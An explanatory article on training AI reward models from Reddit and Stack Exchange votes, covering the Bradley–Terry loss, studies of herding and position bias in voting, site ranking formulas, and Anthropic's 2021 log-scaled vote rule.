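# Training reward models on community votes

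## How votes become a training signal

Readers on Reddit, Stack Overflow and many other forums can vote a contribution up or down, and the site shows the total beside it. Since 2020, researchers have used these totals to train reward models, which some papers call preference models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a number estimating how much people would like it. Developers use this number to steer a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, towards answers that people prefer.

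Votes take the place of rankings that developers would otherwise pay people to make. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The data for its reward model covered 33,000 prompts. Rankings of this quality are expensive, which is partly why *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used public forums. Data sets of careful human comparisons typically held thousands or tens of thousands of pairs of texts, while the paper's data sets from public sources held millions. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

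However, people cast those votes for their own reasons, not to train a model. The votes are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that developers later treat as a rating. How well this works depends on what the votes record and how researchers convert them into a training signal.

### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into a probability for each possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with one that converts the hidden state into a single number, or scalar. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training from human feedback, describes this as the most common design.

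The score comes from the last token, because by then the network has read the whole prompt and answer. Askell and colleagues made their models more accurate by putting a special marker at the end of every text and taking the score there. They guess that this helped because one or two extra words can reverse the sentiment of a statement, so a score is more reliable once the text is known to be complete.

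The simplest use of the finished reward model is to rank answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. Developers can also train the language model on the highest-scoring answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, changes the language model more directly. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For InstructGPT, OpenAI did this with 31,000 prompts. The quantity that PPO maximises is usually the score less a penalty:

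$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before training. The penalty grows as an answer becomes more probable than it was at the start, and $\beta$ sets its strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and that the penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from such text. The penalty offers less protection against faults in the ratings themselves. If readers gave more votes to jokes than to correct answers, and the reward model learned this pattern, PPO would make jokes more probable.

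Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from pairwise labels. A pairwise label is a record that people preferred one of two answers to the same prompt, without any indication of how much. To connect such records with scores, researchers need an assumption about how preferences arise, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B to a prompt $x$ have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

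$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of one half. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and stuck.

Training looks for rewards under which the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $w$ and loser $l$, the network minimises the loss

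$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)=\log\left(1+e^{\,r_l-r_w}\right)$$

Suppose the network gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the predicted chance that people prefer A is 69 per cent. If the label is A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the label is B, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17. The next training step moves the winner's reward up and the loser's down. The size of the gradient on each reward equals the probability that the network gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 if A won and 0.69 if B won.

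Now add 5 to both rewards. They become 6.2 and 5.4, the difference is still 0.8, and neither the prediction nor the loss changes. The same holds for any amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, since the factor $e^{f(x)}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_A+f(x)}}{e^{r_A+f(x)}+e^{r_B+f(x)}}=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that is the same for every possible answer to a given question. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, and that the same language model is best under both when training includes the penalty described above. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change how much better one answer scores than another.

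Training on pairs leaves the reward's zero point arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues had to set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Training on pairs also makes scores unsafe to compare across prompts. If an answer about tax law scores 3 and an answer about sourdough scores 1, the first isn't necessarily better.

### What voters do

An upvote is a click in favour of a post or comment, and a downvote is a click against it. The net score is upvotes minus downvotes. In an example from the beginner's guide *What Is Reddit?*, a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. Each user has one vote per post and can change it later. Reddit puts the highest-scoring comments at the top unless the reader chooses another order, and it may hide comments with more downvotes than upvotes, depending on the reader's settings (Pew Research Center, 2016).

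Stack Overflow tells users in its help pages that an upvote marks a post as interesting, well researched and useful, and that a downvote marks it as wrong, badly researched or unclear. On the same page, it also recommends upvoting to thank an author for their effort, which is slightly different from judging the post's quality. The person who asked the question can also accept one answer, which means only that the answer worked for them, according to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* Many askers never return to accept an answer, and those who do may not change their choice when a better one arrives.

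Community votes differ considerably from commissioned ratings. OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test and worked from written instructions. In each task they ranked four to nine answers to one prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Two contractors still agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, so paid comparisons are noisy too. But the same people read every answer in a set, with the same attention.

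Users decide for themselves whether to vote, within limits that the site sets. On Stack Overflow, a user historically needed 15 points of reputation, which the site awards for well-received contributions, to vote up and 125 to vote down. Stack Overflow (2025) only recently announced "free votes" for newcomers, so the great majority of votes in existing data sets came from people who had already earned some reputation there. Sites also differ in whether they penalize voters for downvoting. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) noted that downvoters lose reputation on Stack Overflow but lose nothing on Reddit, and presumed that this made downvotes much rarer on Stack Overflow. A score of −2 may well reflect stronger disapproval on Stack Overflow than on Reddit.

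Voters also see how others have voted. Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) explained that the company made the buttons and the score prominent so that good material would rise and users would earn privileges. Jon Skeet, a prolific contributor, observed in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* (2009) that an answer with a couple of votes gets more readers than an answer with none, and so collects more votes. He also noticed "sympathy" votes for answers that had sunk below zero without quite deserving it. The influence of a visible score on later votes is called herding, and researchers have tested for it in experiments.

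Finally, each vote applies to a single answer. A visitor may read the top answer, find that it solves the problem, upvote it and leave without scrolling down to the others. A researcher who later compares the vote totals of two answers is therefore making a comparison that few of the voters may have made.

### One thread, three answers

A hypothetical thread illustrates what goes into a vote total. Someone asks a programming forum how to remove repeated entries from a list while keeping the order. Answer A arrives within ten minutes and gives a method that works but is slow on long lists. The asker tries it, accepts it and never returns. Answer B follows about 500 days later with a faster method. Answer C appears after 980 days and explains both methods and when each fails. A researcher downloads the thread on day 1,000.

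| Answer | Days online | Readers per day | All readers | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Net votes per 100 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 110 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| B | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 42 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 100 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each answer's net score is its days online times its readers per day times its net votes per reader. For A that is 1,000 × 5 × 0.02, for B 500 × 2 × 0.04, and for C 20 × 5 × 0.06. Only net votes per reader depends much on the quality of the answer, and ranking the three answers by it reverses their order by net score. If C had A's 5,000 readers and kept its own approval rate, it would score 300.

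The factors also affect one another. B has few readers per day because it sits below A, and it sits below A because A had 500 days to gather votes. C is lower still and would have almost no readers if a newsletter had not linked to it.

The download contains the votes and posting times but not each answer's exposure, meaning the number of people who saw it and could have voted on it, so a researcher cannot divide votes by readers. Even if they could, the result would not settle which answer readers liked more. Six upvotes from 100 readers are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 12 per cent, so C is probably better liked than A but may or may not be better liked than B. People who follow a link from a newsletter may also be more generous, or more expert, than people with a broken program who arrive from a search engine.

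### Regression, yes/no labels and pairs

Researchers have turned counts like these into training targets in three ways. These methods use different targets and losses but can use the same network.

The most literal way to use votes is regression, in which the network learns to predict the count itself. The usual loss is the squared error, $(r-s)^2$, where $r$ is the network's prediction and $s$ is the actual score. Raw counts make poor targets because the network would mostly learn to fit a few famous posts. If it predicts 50 for all three answers in the thread, the squared errors are 2,500, 100 and 1,936. One answer elsewhere with a net score of 2,000 would add an error of about 3.8 million, more than 800 times the other three together. Researchers therefore shrink large values first, either by taking logarithms or by clipping, which replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit. Gorbatovski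 and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, also divided each answer's votes by the number of answers to the question, because they regarded a question's age and popularity as sources of bias.

Regression keeps information about how successful an answer was, and it can use questions that have only one answer. However, much of the variation in vote counts comes from the questions. A middling answer to a question that every beginner asks will outscore an excellent answer about an obscure printer. A network that predicts votes well must therefore estimate the question's popularity, which depends only on the prompt. As shown above, this part of the prediction cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so it cannot help to choose between them.

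The researcher can instead turn the count into a yes/no label by marking each text as a success or a failure according to a threshold, then train the network to predict the probability $p$ of success. The loss, binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for a success and $-\log(1-p)$ for a failure, so a prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 if the text succeeded and 1.20 if it did not. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) labelled a Reddit comment a success if its score reached at least 40 per cent of the score of the comment above it, and then used the predicted probability as the reward in PPO. A relative threshold like this partly adjusts for the size of the community. Like regression, binary classification needs only one text at a time.

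In the invented thread, the question takes the place of the parent comment. Its net score is 60, so the rule sets the bar at 24. A and B both pass and get the same label, despite their scores of 100 and 40. C fails, mainly because it is new. At its present rate of 0.3 net votes a day, it would reach the bar after 80 days online. If the question's score stayed the same, a researcher who downloaded the thread two months later would therefore give the same text the opposite label.

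The most common approach is to compare two answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues randomly picked two answers with different net scores, labeled the higher-scoring one the winner, and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. A question with a single answer yields no pair, so this approach can discard a lot of data. After Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk filtered their Stack Overflow questions for a pairwise version of their experiment, only 3,076 had more than one answer. The label also doesn't reflect the size of the lead, so 100 votes against 40 is treated the same as 41 against 40.

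In exchange, the popularity of the question no longer matters. If ten times as many people had visited the thread and voted in the same proportions, the scores would be 1,000, 400 and 60, and every label would stay the same. Differences in the answers' age and audience can still affect the labels. The thread yields three pairs (A beats B, A beats C and B beats C), and all three contradict the order of approval among the people who read the answers. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to give its highest score to A, the slow method that was posted first.

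## What a vote count measures

In the invented thread, the slow method got the highest score mainly because it had been online longest and sat highest on the page. Researchers have measured such effects on real sites, often by giving a post a random vote or a random place in a list and watching what later readers did. They need a definition of quality that doesn't depend on the final score. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article had the same number of readers and none of them could see earlier votes. This definition covers only what readers like, so a funny wrong answer could count as high quality. Still, it describes what a researcher hopes to extract from a vote count, which also reflects time, visibility and herding.

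### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported the central experiment on herding in *Social influence bias* (*Science*, 2013). They worked with a news site where users post links, comment, and vote on both. They could not name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it works much like Reddit.

Between December 2010 and May 2011, researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. Comments in one group received a fake upvote as soon as they appeared, comments in another received a fake downvote, and the rest received neither. The untreated group had 95,290 comments, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, which leaves about 6,000 with a fake vote. Because the assignment was random, the groups had no systematic difference in quality, so any later gap between them must come from the fake votes.

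The next person to view an upvoted comment was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the next viewer of an untreated one. Upvoted comments also finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average and were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high score.

Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. A comment that received one attracted more downvotes, but it also attracted extra upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting an injustice, and these outweighed the added downvotes. "People are more skeptical of negative social influence," Aral said. Skeet's "sympathy" votes on Stack Overflow look like the same behaviour.

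A fake upvote could raise a comment's score by drawing more people to vote or by changing what they think of the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that the team told these effects apart by following the same users over time and seeing when each one voted up, voted down or abstained. The fake votes did lead more people to vote, but the team found little sign that they brought in a different type of voter. The proportion of upvotes within groups of similar users also changed, so opinion change was at least part of the effect. A researcher who knows how many people read each comment can correct for the extra readers by dividing votes by readers, but this doesn't correct for the change in opinion.

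Muchnik and colleagues found herding in stories on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in stories on economics, IT, fun or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether a topic's subjectivity or emotional content might explain the difference. Duncan Watts, a sociologist who had run earlier experiments on social influence, wondered whether the bias towards positive votes occurred only on this site.

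### The same experiment on Reddit

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar test on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and, after a random delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same with the newest comment under a post that was gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes. They collected 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

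| Random vote | Average final score of posts | Average final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | 11.0% higher | No significant change |
| One downvote | 5.2% lower | 37.4% lower |

Here the downvotes did lasting damage, especially to comments, probably because the two sites order comments differently. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site in the earlier experiment ranked comments only by time, so a fake vote changed the visible number but not the comment's place on the page. Reddit ranks comments by their votes and by default displays only the top 200. In a large thread, a single early downvote may push a new comment out of sight, where nobody can offset it with an upvote. Glenski and Weninger suggested this explanation but couldn't test it because they hadn't recorded each comment's position.

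The averages can mislead because a few very popular posts dominate them. More than half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes. When Glenski and Weninger compared the whole distribution of scores instead of the mean, upvoted comments did score higher than untreated ones. The effect on comments also faded when the upvote came later, and an upvote that arrived an hour after the comment made little or no difference, depending on the statistical test.

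### How votes buy exposure

On any site that sorts by score, votes and visibility feed each other in a loop, as they did for answer A in the invented thread. Reddit once published its code, so it is possible to calculate how much exposure a vote buys. Miller, in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, gives the "hot" ranking for posts as

$$\text{hot}=y\log_{10}z+\frac{t}{45000}$$

Let $x$ be the net score. Then $y$ is 1 if $x$ is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative, while $z$ is the absolute value of $x$, or 1 if $x$ is zero. The time $t$ is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to when the user submitted the post. Reddit lists the posts with the highest values first. A post's $t$ never changes, but newer posts have a larger $t$, so old posts move down the list unless they gain votes.

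Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net score to tie with one submitted 12.5 hours later. A new post with a score of 10 ties with a 12.5-hour-old post with a score of 100, or a 25-hour-old post with a score of 1,000. In general, a post that is $h$ hours older needs $10^{h/12.5}$ times the score, which is about 83 times for a full day.

The logarithm makes early votes far more valuable than late ones. The same point appears in a note in code that developers at Blender, an open-source 3D graphics project, adapted from Reddit's. Going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as being posted $45000\times\log_{10}2$ seconds later, or about 3 hours and 46 minutes. Going from 100 to 101 is worth just over 3 minutes.

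An older version of the formula, which Coderwall reprints as code, also multiplied the time term by $y$, so early downvotes lowered a post's rank much more. Eight years after the starting date, $t/45000$ is about 5,600, so a new post with a score of 1 would have a hot value of about 5,600. One downvote would take its score to 0, making $y$ and therefore both terms zero. The post would then rank below every post on the site with a positive score, however old. In the later version, the same downvote doesn't change the hot value, because scores of 0 and 1 both contribute zero to the sum.

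Hacker News, a site for technology news, has no downvotes on stories and uses a different formula. Apart from some penalties, Stoddard gives the formula as $(u-1)^{0.8}/(a+2)^{1.8}$, where $u$ is the number of upvotes and $a$ is the story's age in hours. A ten-hour-old story needs about 119 upvotes to score the same as a two-hour-old story with 11.

Stoddard used the page breaks on Hacker News to estimate how much position alone affects votes. The site shows 30 stories per page, and few users look at the second page. He selected stories that entered the ranking with exactly 3 upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. These had almost the same ranking value, so whether one landed on the first page depended mostly on which other stories were up then. The median final count was 35 upvotes for stories that started on the first page, 5 for those that started on the second, and 4 for those that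 started on the third.

These formulas apply to posts and stories, but the rules for answers and comments are different and matter more for training data. Stack Exchange sorts answers by net score, and Reddit's default order for comments depends on the balance of upvotes and downvotes. Neither rule takes age into account, so an answer that collected its votes early doesn't lose rank just because it gets older.

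### Nine copies of one music site

A ranking loop on a live site runs only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts solved this in their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by running the same market several times. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with the most downloaded songs listed first. In the ninth, visitors saw the songs in random order without download counts, so downloads there served as a measure of quality.

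Some songs that led in one world went almost unnoticed in another. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) applied the idea to AI-generated images and found that social influence led to different trends in different groups.

A later analysis of the Music Lab data, published by Krumme and colleagues in 2012 and described by Stoddard, found that download counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. In that setting, the loop worked through exposure and didn't change listeners' opinions. Muchnik and colleagues did find that opinions changed, perhaps because an upvote takes less thought than deciding to keep a song.

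### Answer order on Stack Exchange

In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues examined 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. For each vote, they reconstructed the page as it stood just before, then used regression to see which of a dozen attributes best predicted the voter's choice. The two strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the thread's answers. The author's reputation, the readability of the text and the number of links had little influence. Position and word share became better predictors as the number of answers grew.

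These correlations don't prove that voters are careless, since longer answers may be more informative and better answers should be near the top. Another of their results is harder to explain through quality. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, even though acceptance doesn't change the text, and the difference grew with the number of answers. However, people who vote late in a thread's life may be a different and less careful group.

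A change in how Stack Exchange ordered tied answers provided a cleaner test of position. Until August 2009, the site listed them from oldest to newest, and afterwards it shuffled them. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) examined Stack Overflow votes where two answers were tied. On pages with 15 answers, the older of the two had about a 45 per cent chance of getting the vote if it always came first, and about 35 per cent if the order was random. This relative gain of nearly 30 per cent was the largest they found. Random order puts the older answer first only half the time, so its chance in second place must be around 25 per cent, which means that moving up one position nearly doubled it. An earlier study of the same change found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled pages with few and many answers.

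The same team also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of ten questions from a Stack Exchange forum for English learners, workers saw two or eight answers and chose the one they thought most correct. One group saw the answers in random order without scores. The other saw invented scores beside the answers, with the highest on top. With eight answers, both groups favoured those near the top, and the top half took 68 per cent of the choices when scores were shown. With two answers and no scores, workers slightly preferred the second, which the team could not explain. When workers saw two answers with invented scores, their choices followed almost the same pattern as real votes on Stack Exchange, where the order is supposed to reflect merit. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the workers did, so quality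 may have had more influence on those votes.

The invented scores had no significant effect after accounting for position. Scores and positions changed together in this design, so it could not completely separate their effects. But the result is consistent with Muchnik and colleagues, who found no herding in IT stories. The visible score may matter less in a programming thread than in a political one, while position matters in both.

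### Posts that readers missed

Some posts never enter the loop. The researcher Eric Gilbert studied this after his students complained that links they had shared on Reddit failed but succeeded when someone else posted them. Nieman Lab reported in 2013 that 52 per cent of the links that reached Reddit's front page had been posted there at least once before. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, found the same percentage for a different quantity. About 52 per cent of all posts from August 2014 ended with a score of 1 or less, where 1 means that only the author had voted. Olson counted all of these as ignored, although readers may have disliked some of those that scored below 1.

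Stoddard found the same pattern in 61,110 YouTube videos that users posted to Reddit's video community in 2012. He called a post popular if its score was in the top tenth. Of the videos that eventually became popular there and had over a million views on YouTube, only 59 per cent became popular on their first submission. In a reward model's training data, each of the rest would be labelled a failure at first and a success later. Reposting helps Reddit's readers find good material, but it doesn't correct the first post's score.

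### Evidence that votes track quality

Despite all this, Stoddard concluded that the most popular articles on Reddit and Hacker News were mostly among the best. He recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks and modelled the number of votes that article $i$ received in each interval as a Poisson variable, a standard choice for counts, with mean

$$e^{\,q_i+p_j+\beta_1a+\beta_2\log S}$$

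Here $q_i$ is the article's quality, $p_j$ is the effect of position $j$, $a$ is age and $S$ is the displayed score. The method works because articles change position. If many articles gain votes more slowly after slipping from tenth to twentieth place, the model attributes the slowdown to position. An article that gains votes faster than others did in the same place gets a higher quality estimate.

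Stoddard tested the method on Music Lab, using the ninth world, the random one, as an independent check. With data from the eight worlds that had visible counts, the method closely predicted the relative number of downloads in the ninth. On Hacker News, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final scores (1 when two orderings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.80. On Reddit, it ranged from 0.54 in the world news community to 0.75 in one for curious facts. Mediocre articles rarely came top, and good ones rarely ended with low scores.

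This evidence has two weaknesses. Of about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News in that period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Stoddard could not estimate the quality of the others, so the correlations apply only to those 1,500. He also estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so his estimates probably agree with the scores more closely than an outside measure of quality would.

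Other studies support the same conclusion. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, describes a study of pictures that users submitted repeatedly. The study allowed for earlier submissions and the choice of community, and it supported the view that good content "speaks for itself". In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions in which it had appeared. The two oldest answers to each question did about equally well whether workers saw two answers or eight, with rank correlations of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them, so the workers were evidently responding to something in the text.

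A ranking can be decent overall even when position strongly affects votes. A 30 per cent advantage from position reverses the order of two answers only if their fair scores differ by less than 30 per cent. An answer that readers like three times as much as the one above it will usually overtake it, unless the feedback loop has had time to multiply the higher answer's advantage.

### What comparison within a thread removes

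Training on pairs of answers to the same question deals with some of these biases and leaves others in place.

| Source of bias | Effect of comparing answers in one thread |
|---|---|
| Popularity of the question | Removed, since both answers belong to the same question |
| Rank of the whole thread on the site | Reduced: both answers share the traffic, but one that arrives after the rush misses most of it |
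| Voting habits of the community or topic | Reduced: both answers face the same voters, but herding makes some topics less reliable |
| Time online | Left: the older answer has had longer to collect votes |
| Position on the page | Left: one answer always stands above the other |
| Herding on visible scores | Left: the two answers display different scores |
| Acceptance by the asker | Left: at most one answer has the tick |
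| Share of the page | Left: the longer answer takes up more of it |
| Answers that nobody saw | Left: an unseen answer looks like a loser |

Researchers can reduce the effect of posting time by pairing only answers posted at about the same moment, and the effect of position by weighting votes according to the estimated chance that a reader saw the answer. Neither step removes herding, but Reddit has a partial remedy. Tausczik and Cupani explain in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* that moderators have been able to hide comment scores for a fixed period since 2013. Some votes in Reddit data therefore come from readers who could not see the total.

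How much the remaining biases harm a reward model depends on whether they leave traces in the text, because the text is all the model reads. Suppose that readers with equal exposure would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and that luck reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels regardless of what the answers contain. The data will then show A winning with probability

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$$

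With $p=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, this gives 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A's reward is still higher. As long as chance reverses fewer than half the labels, enough data will recover the right order. A random first vote, like those Muchnik and colleagues cast, causes this kind of error.

Length is different because, within a thread, the answer with the larger share of the words is always the longer one. If voters favour that answer because it catches the eye, the labels will be consistently biased towards long answers, and a reward model can learn the same bias. More data will only strengthen it. Early arrival is probably an intermediate case, since the model can't see posting times but may pick up signs of haste or expertise. Research that Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues cite found that the first people to answer on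 Stack Overflow tend to have higher reputations than those who answer later.

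## Log-scaled votes in Anthropic's 2021 preference models

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models on forum votes before training them on small sets of careful human comparisons. For the Stack Exchange data, they replaced each answer's votes with a log-scaled score, so that each doubling of votes raises the score by about the same amount. Other researchers have since borrowed the idea, including Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk, who used it for Stack Overflow. However, the Anthropic team trained on pairs of answers, where log scaling has much less effect than in regression.

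### The scoring rule

For an answer with $v$ votes, the score is

$$s=\operatorname{round}\left(\log_2(1+v)\right)+a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. If $v$ is negative, the score is −1. Askell and colleagues describe $v$ as the number of upvotes, but a count of upvotes can't be negative, so they must mean the net score that Stack Exchange displays beside each answer. The 1 inside the logarithm gives an answer without votes a score of 0. Without it, the formula would fail, because zero has no logarithm.

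| Net score | log₂(1 + net score) | Log-scaled score | Log-scaled score if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Undefined | −1 | Not specified |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 6.66 | 7 | 8 |
| 120 | 6.92 | 7 | 8 |
| 250 | 7.97 | 8 | 9 |

Because of the rounding, each score covers a range of vote counts, and the ranges are wider at higher scores. A score of 2 covers 2 to 4 votes, a score of 3 covers 5 to 10, and a score of 7 covers 90 to 180.

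For each question, the team sampled two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions that had no such pair.

### What the logarithm does to pairs

The answer with more votes also has the larger logarithm, so taking logarithms never changes which answer wins. It doesn't change how much a pair counts in training either, because Askell and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't depend on the size of the lead in votes.

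The scoring rule can therefore affect training only through the rounding, the bonus for acceptance and the floor at −1. Some examples show how:

| Net scores of the two answers | Log-scaled scores | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | The answer with 2 wins |
| 89 and 90 | 6 and 7 | The answer with 90 wins |
| 100 and 120 | 7 and 7 | None, because the pair is a tie |
| 90 and 180 | 7 and 7 | None, because the pair is a tie |
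| −3 and −1 | −1 and −1 | None, because the pair is a tie |
| 45 (accepted) and 89 | 7 and 6 | The answer with 45 wins |

Rounding removes some pairs with similar scores, but it does so unevenly. If votes arrive independently, a count of 100 could easily have been 90 or 110 by chance. The rule keeps a result of 2 to 1, which could easily be due to chance, but drops 180 to 90, which is very unlikely to be, since the gap is more than five standard deviations.

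A better argument for ignoring moderate differences between large counts is that an answer's position on the page and its time online tend to multiply its votes, so they can produce a lead of 20 or 30 per cent at any vote count. Treating 100 and 120 votes as a tie keeps some of these doubtful leads out of the data. Some remain, though, since answers with 89 and 90 votes fall on either side of a boundary between two scores and still produce a label.

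The acceptance bonus has a larger effect. Adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm doubles the number inside it:

$$\log_2(1+v)+1=\log_2(2+2v)=\log_2\bigl(1+(2v+1)\bigr)$$

An accepted answer with $v$ votes therefore gets the same score as an unaccepted answer with $2v+1$ votes. Acceptance is equivalent to one extra vote for an answer with no votes and 46 extra votes for an answer with 45, so an accepted answer with 45 votes scores higher than an unaccepted one with 89. Wang and colleagues later used plain net scores and counted acceptance as one extra upvote, so under their rule the answer with 89 votes would score higher.

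A bonus this large gives a lot of weight to one person's opinion. It also counts some of that opinion's influence twice, since Burghardt and colleagues found that voters already favour accepted answers. About half of the questions in their Stack Exchange data had an accepted answer, so the bonus could affect a large share of pairs.

Every answer with a negative score is assigned −1, so an answer that one reader disliked ties with an answer that thirty readers disliked, and the team could not pair the two. Both still rank below an answer with no votes.

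The rule doesn't change the three pairs or their winners in the invented thread about repeated list entries. Answer A has 100 votes and the asker's acceptance, so it scores 8. B has 40 votes and scores 5, and C has 6 votes and scores 3.

Askell and colleagues describe no correction for posting time. Burghardt and colleagues found that an answer's age and its place in the order of posting were not particularly important in predicting which answer a vote would go to. But that result concerns single votes, and older answers still have had more time to collect votes.

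Askell and colleagues did not compare log-scaled scores with raw counts, so their results can't show whether the logarithm helped. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that pairs with small vote gaps trained reward models about as well as pairs with large gaps.

A logarithm matters more if it enters the loss. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained with the margin loss

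$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda-(r_w-r_l)\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\log_{10}\frac{v_w}{v_l}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the winner and the loser, and $v_w$ and $v_l$ are their votes. The loss reaches zero once the winner's reward leads by at least $\lambda$. With 100 votes against 40, the required lead is 0.40, while with 41 against 40 it is only 0.01. The network therefore has to separate the answers further when the votes are more lopsided. Rosset and colleagues cite the Anthropic rule as a precedent and report that this margin worked best, but they do not publish a comparison with raw counts.

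### Three sources of training pairs

Askell and colleagues prepared 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. For each source, they also held back a test set about 1 per cent the size of the training set. They also trained on a mixture of all three, which was about 70 per cent Stack Exchange.

The Reddit rule compared raw upvote counts, with no logarithm, rounding or bonus. For each post, the team took two sequences of comments that were identical except for the last comment, and labeled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. Both last comments replied to the same text, but one could have been posted much earlier than the other, and a lead of one vote was enough to decide the label.

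The team limited the Reddit data to communities that they believed had the best material, including AskHistorians, askscience, explainlikeimfive, Showerthoughts and SkincareAddiction. They removed deleted comments and comments by bots. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's conduct, because it overlapped with one of the data sets they planned to use for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific data set).

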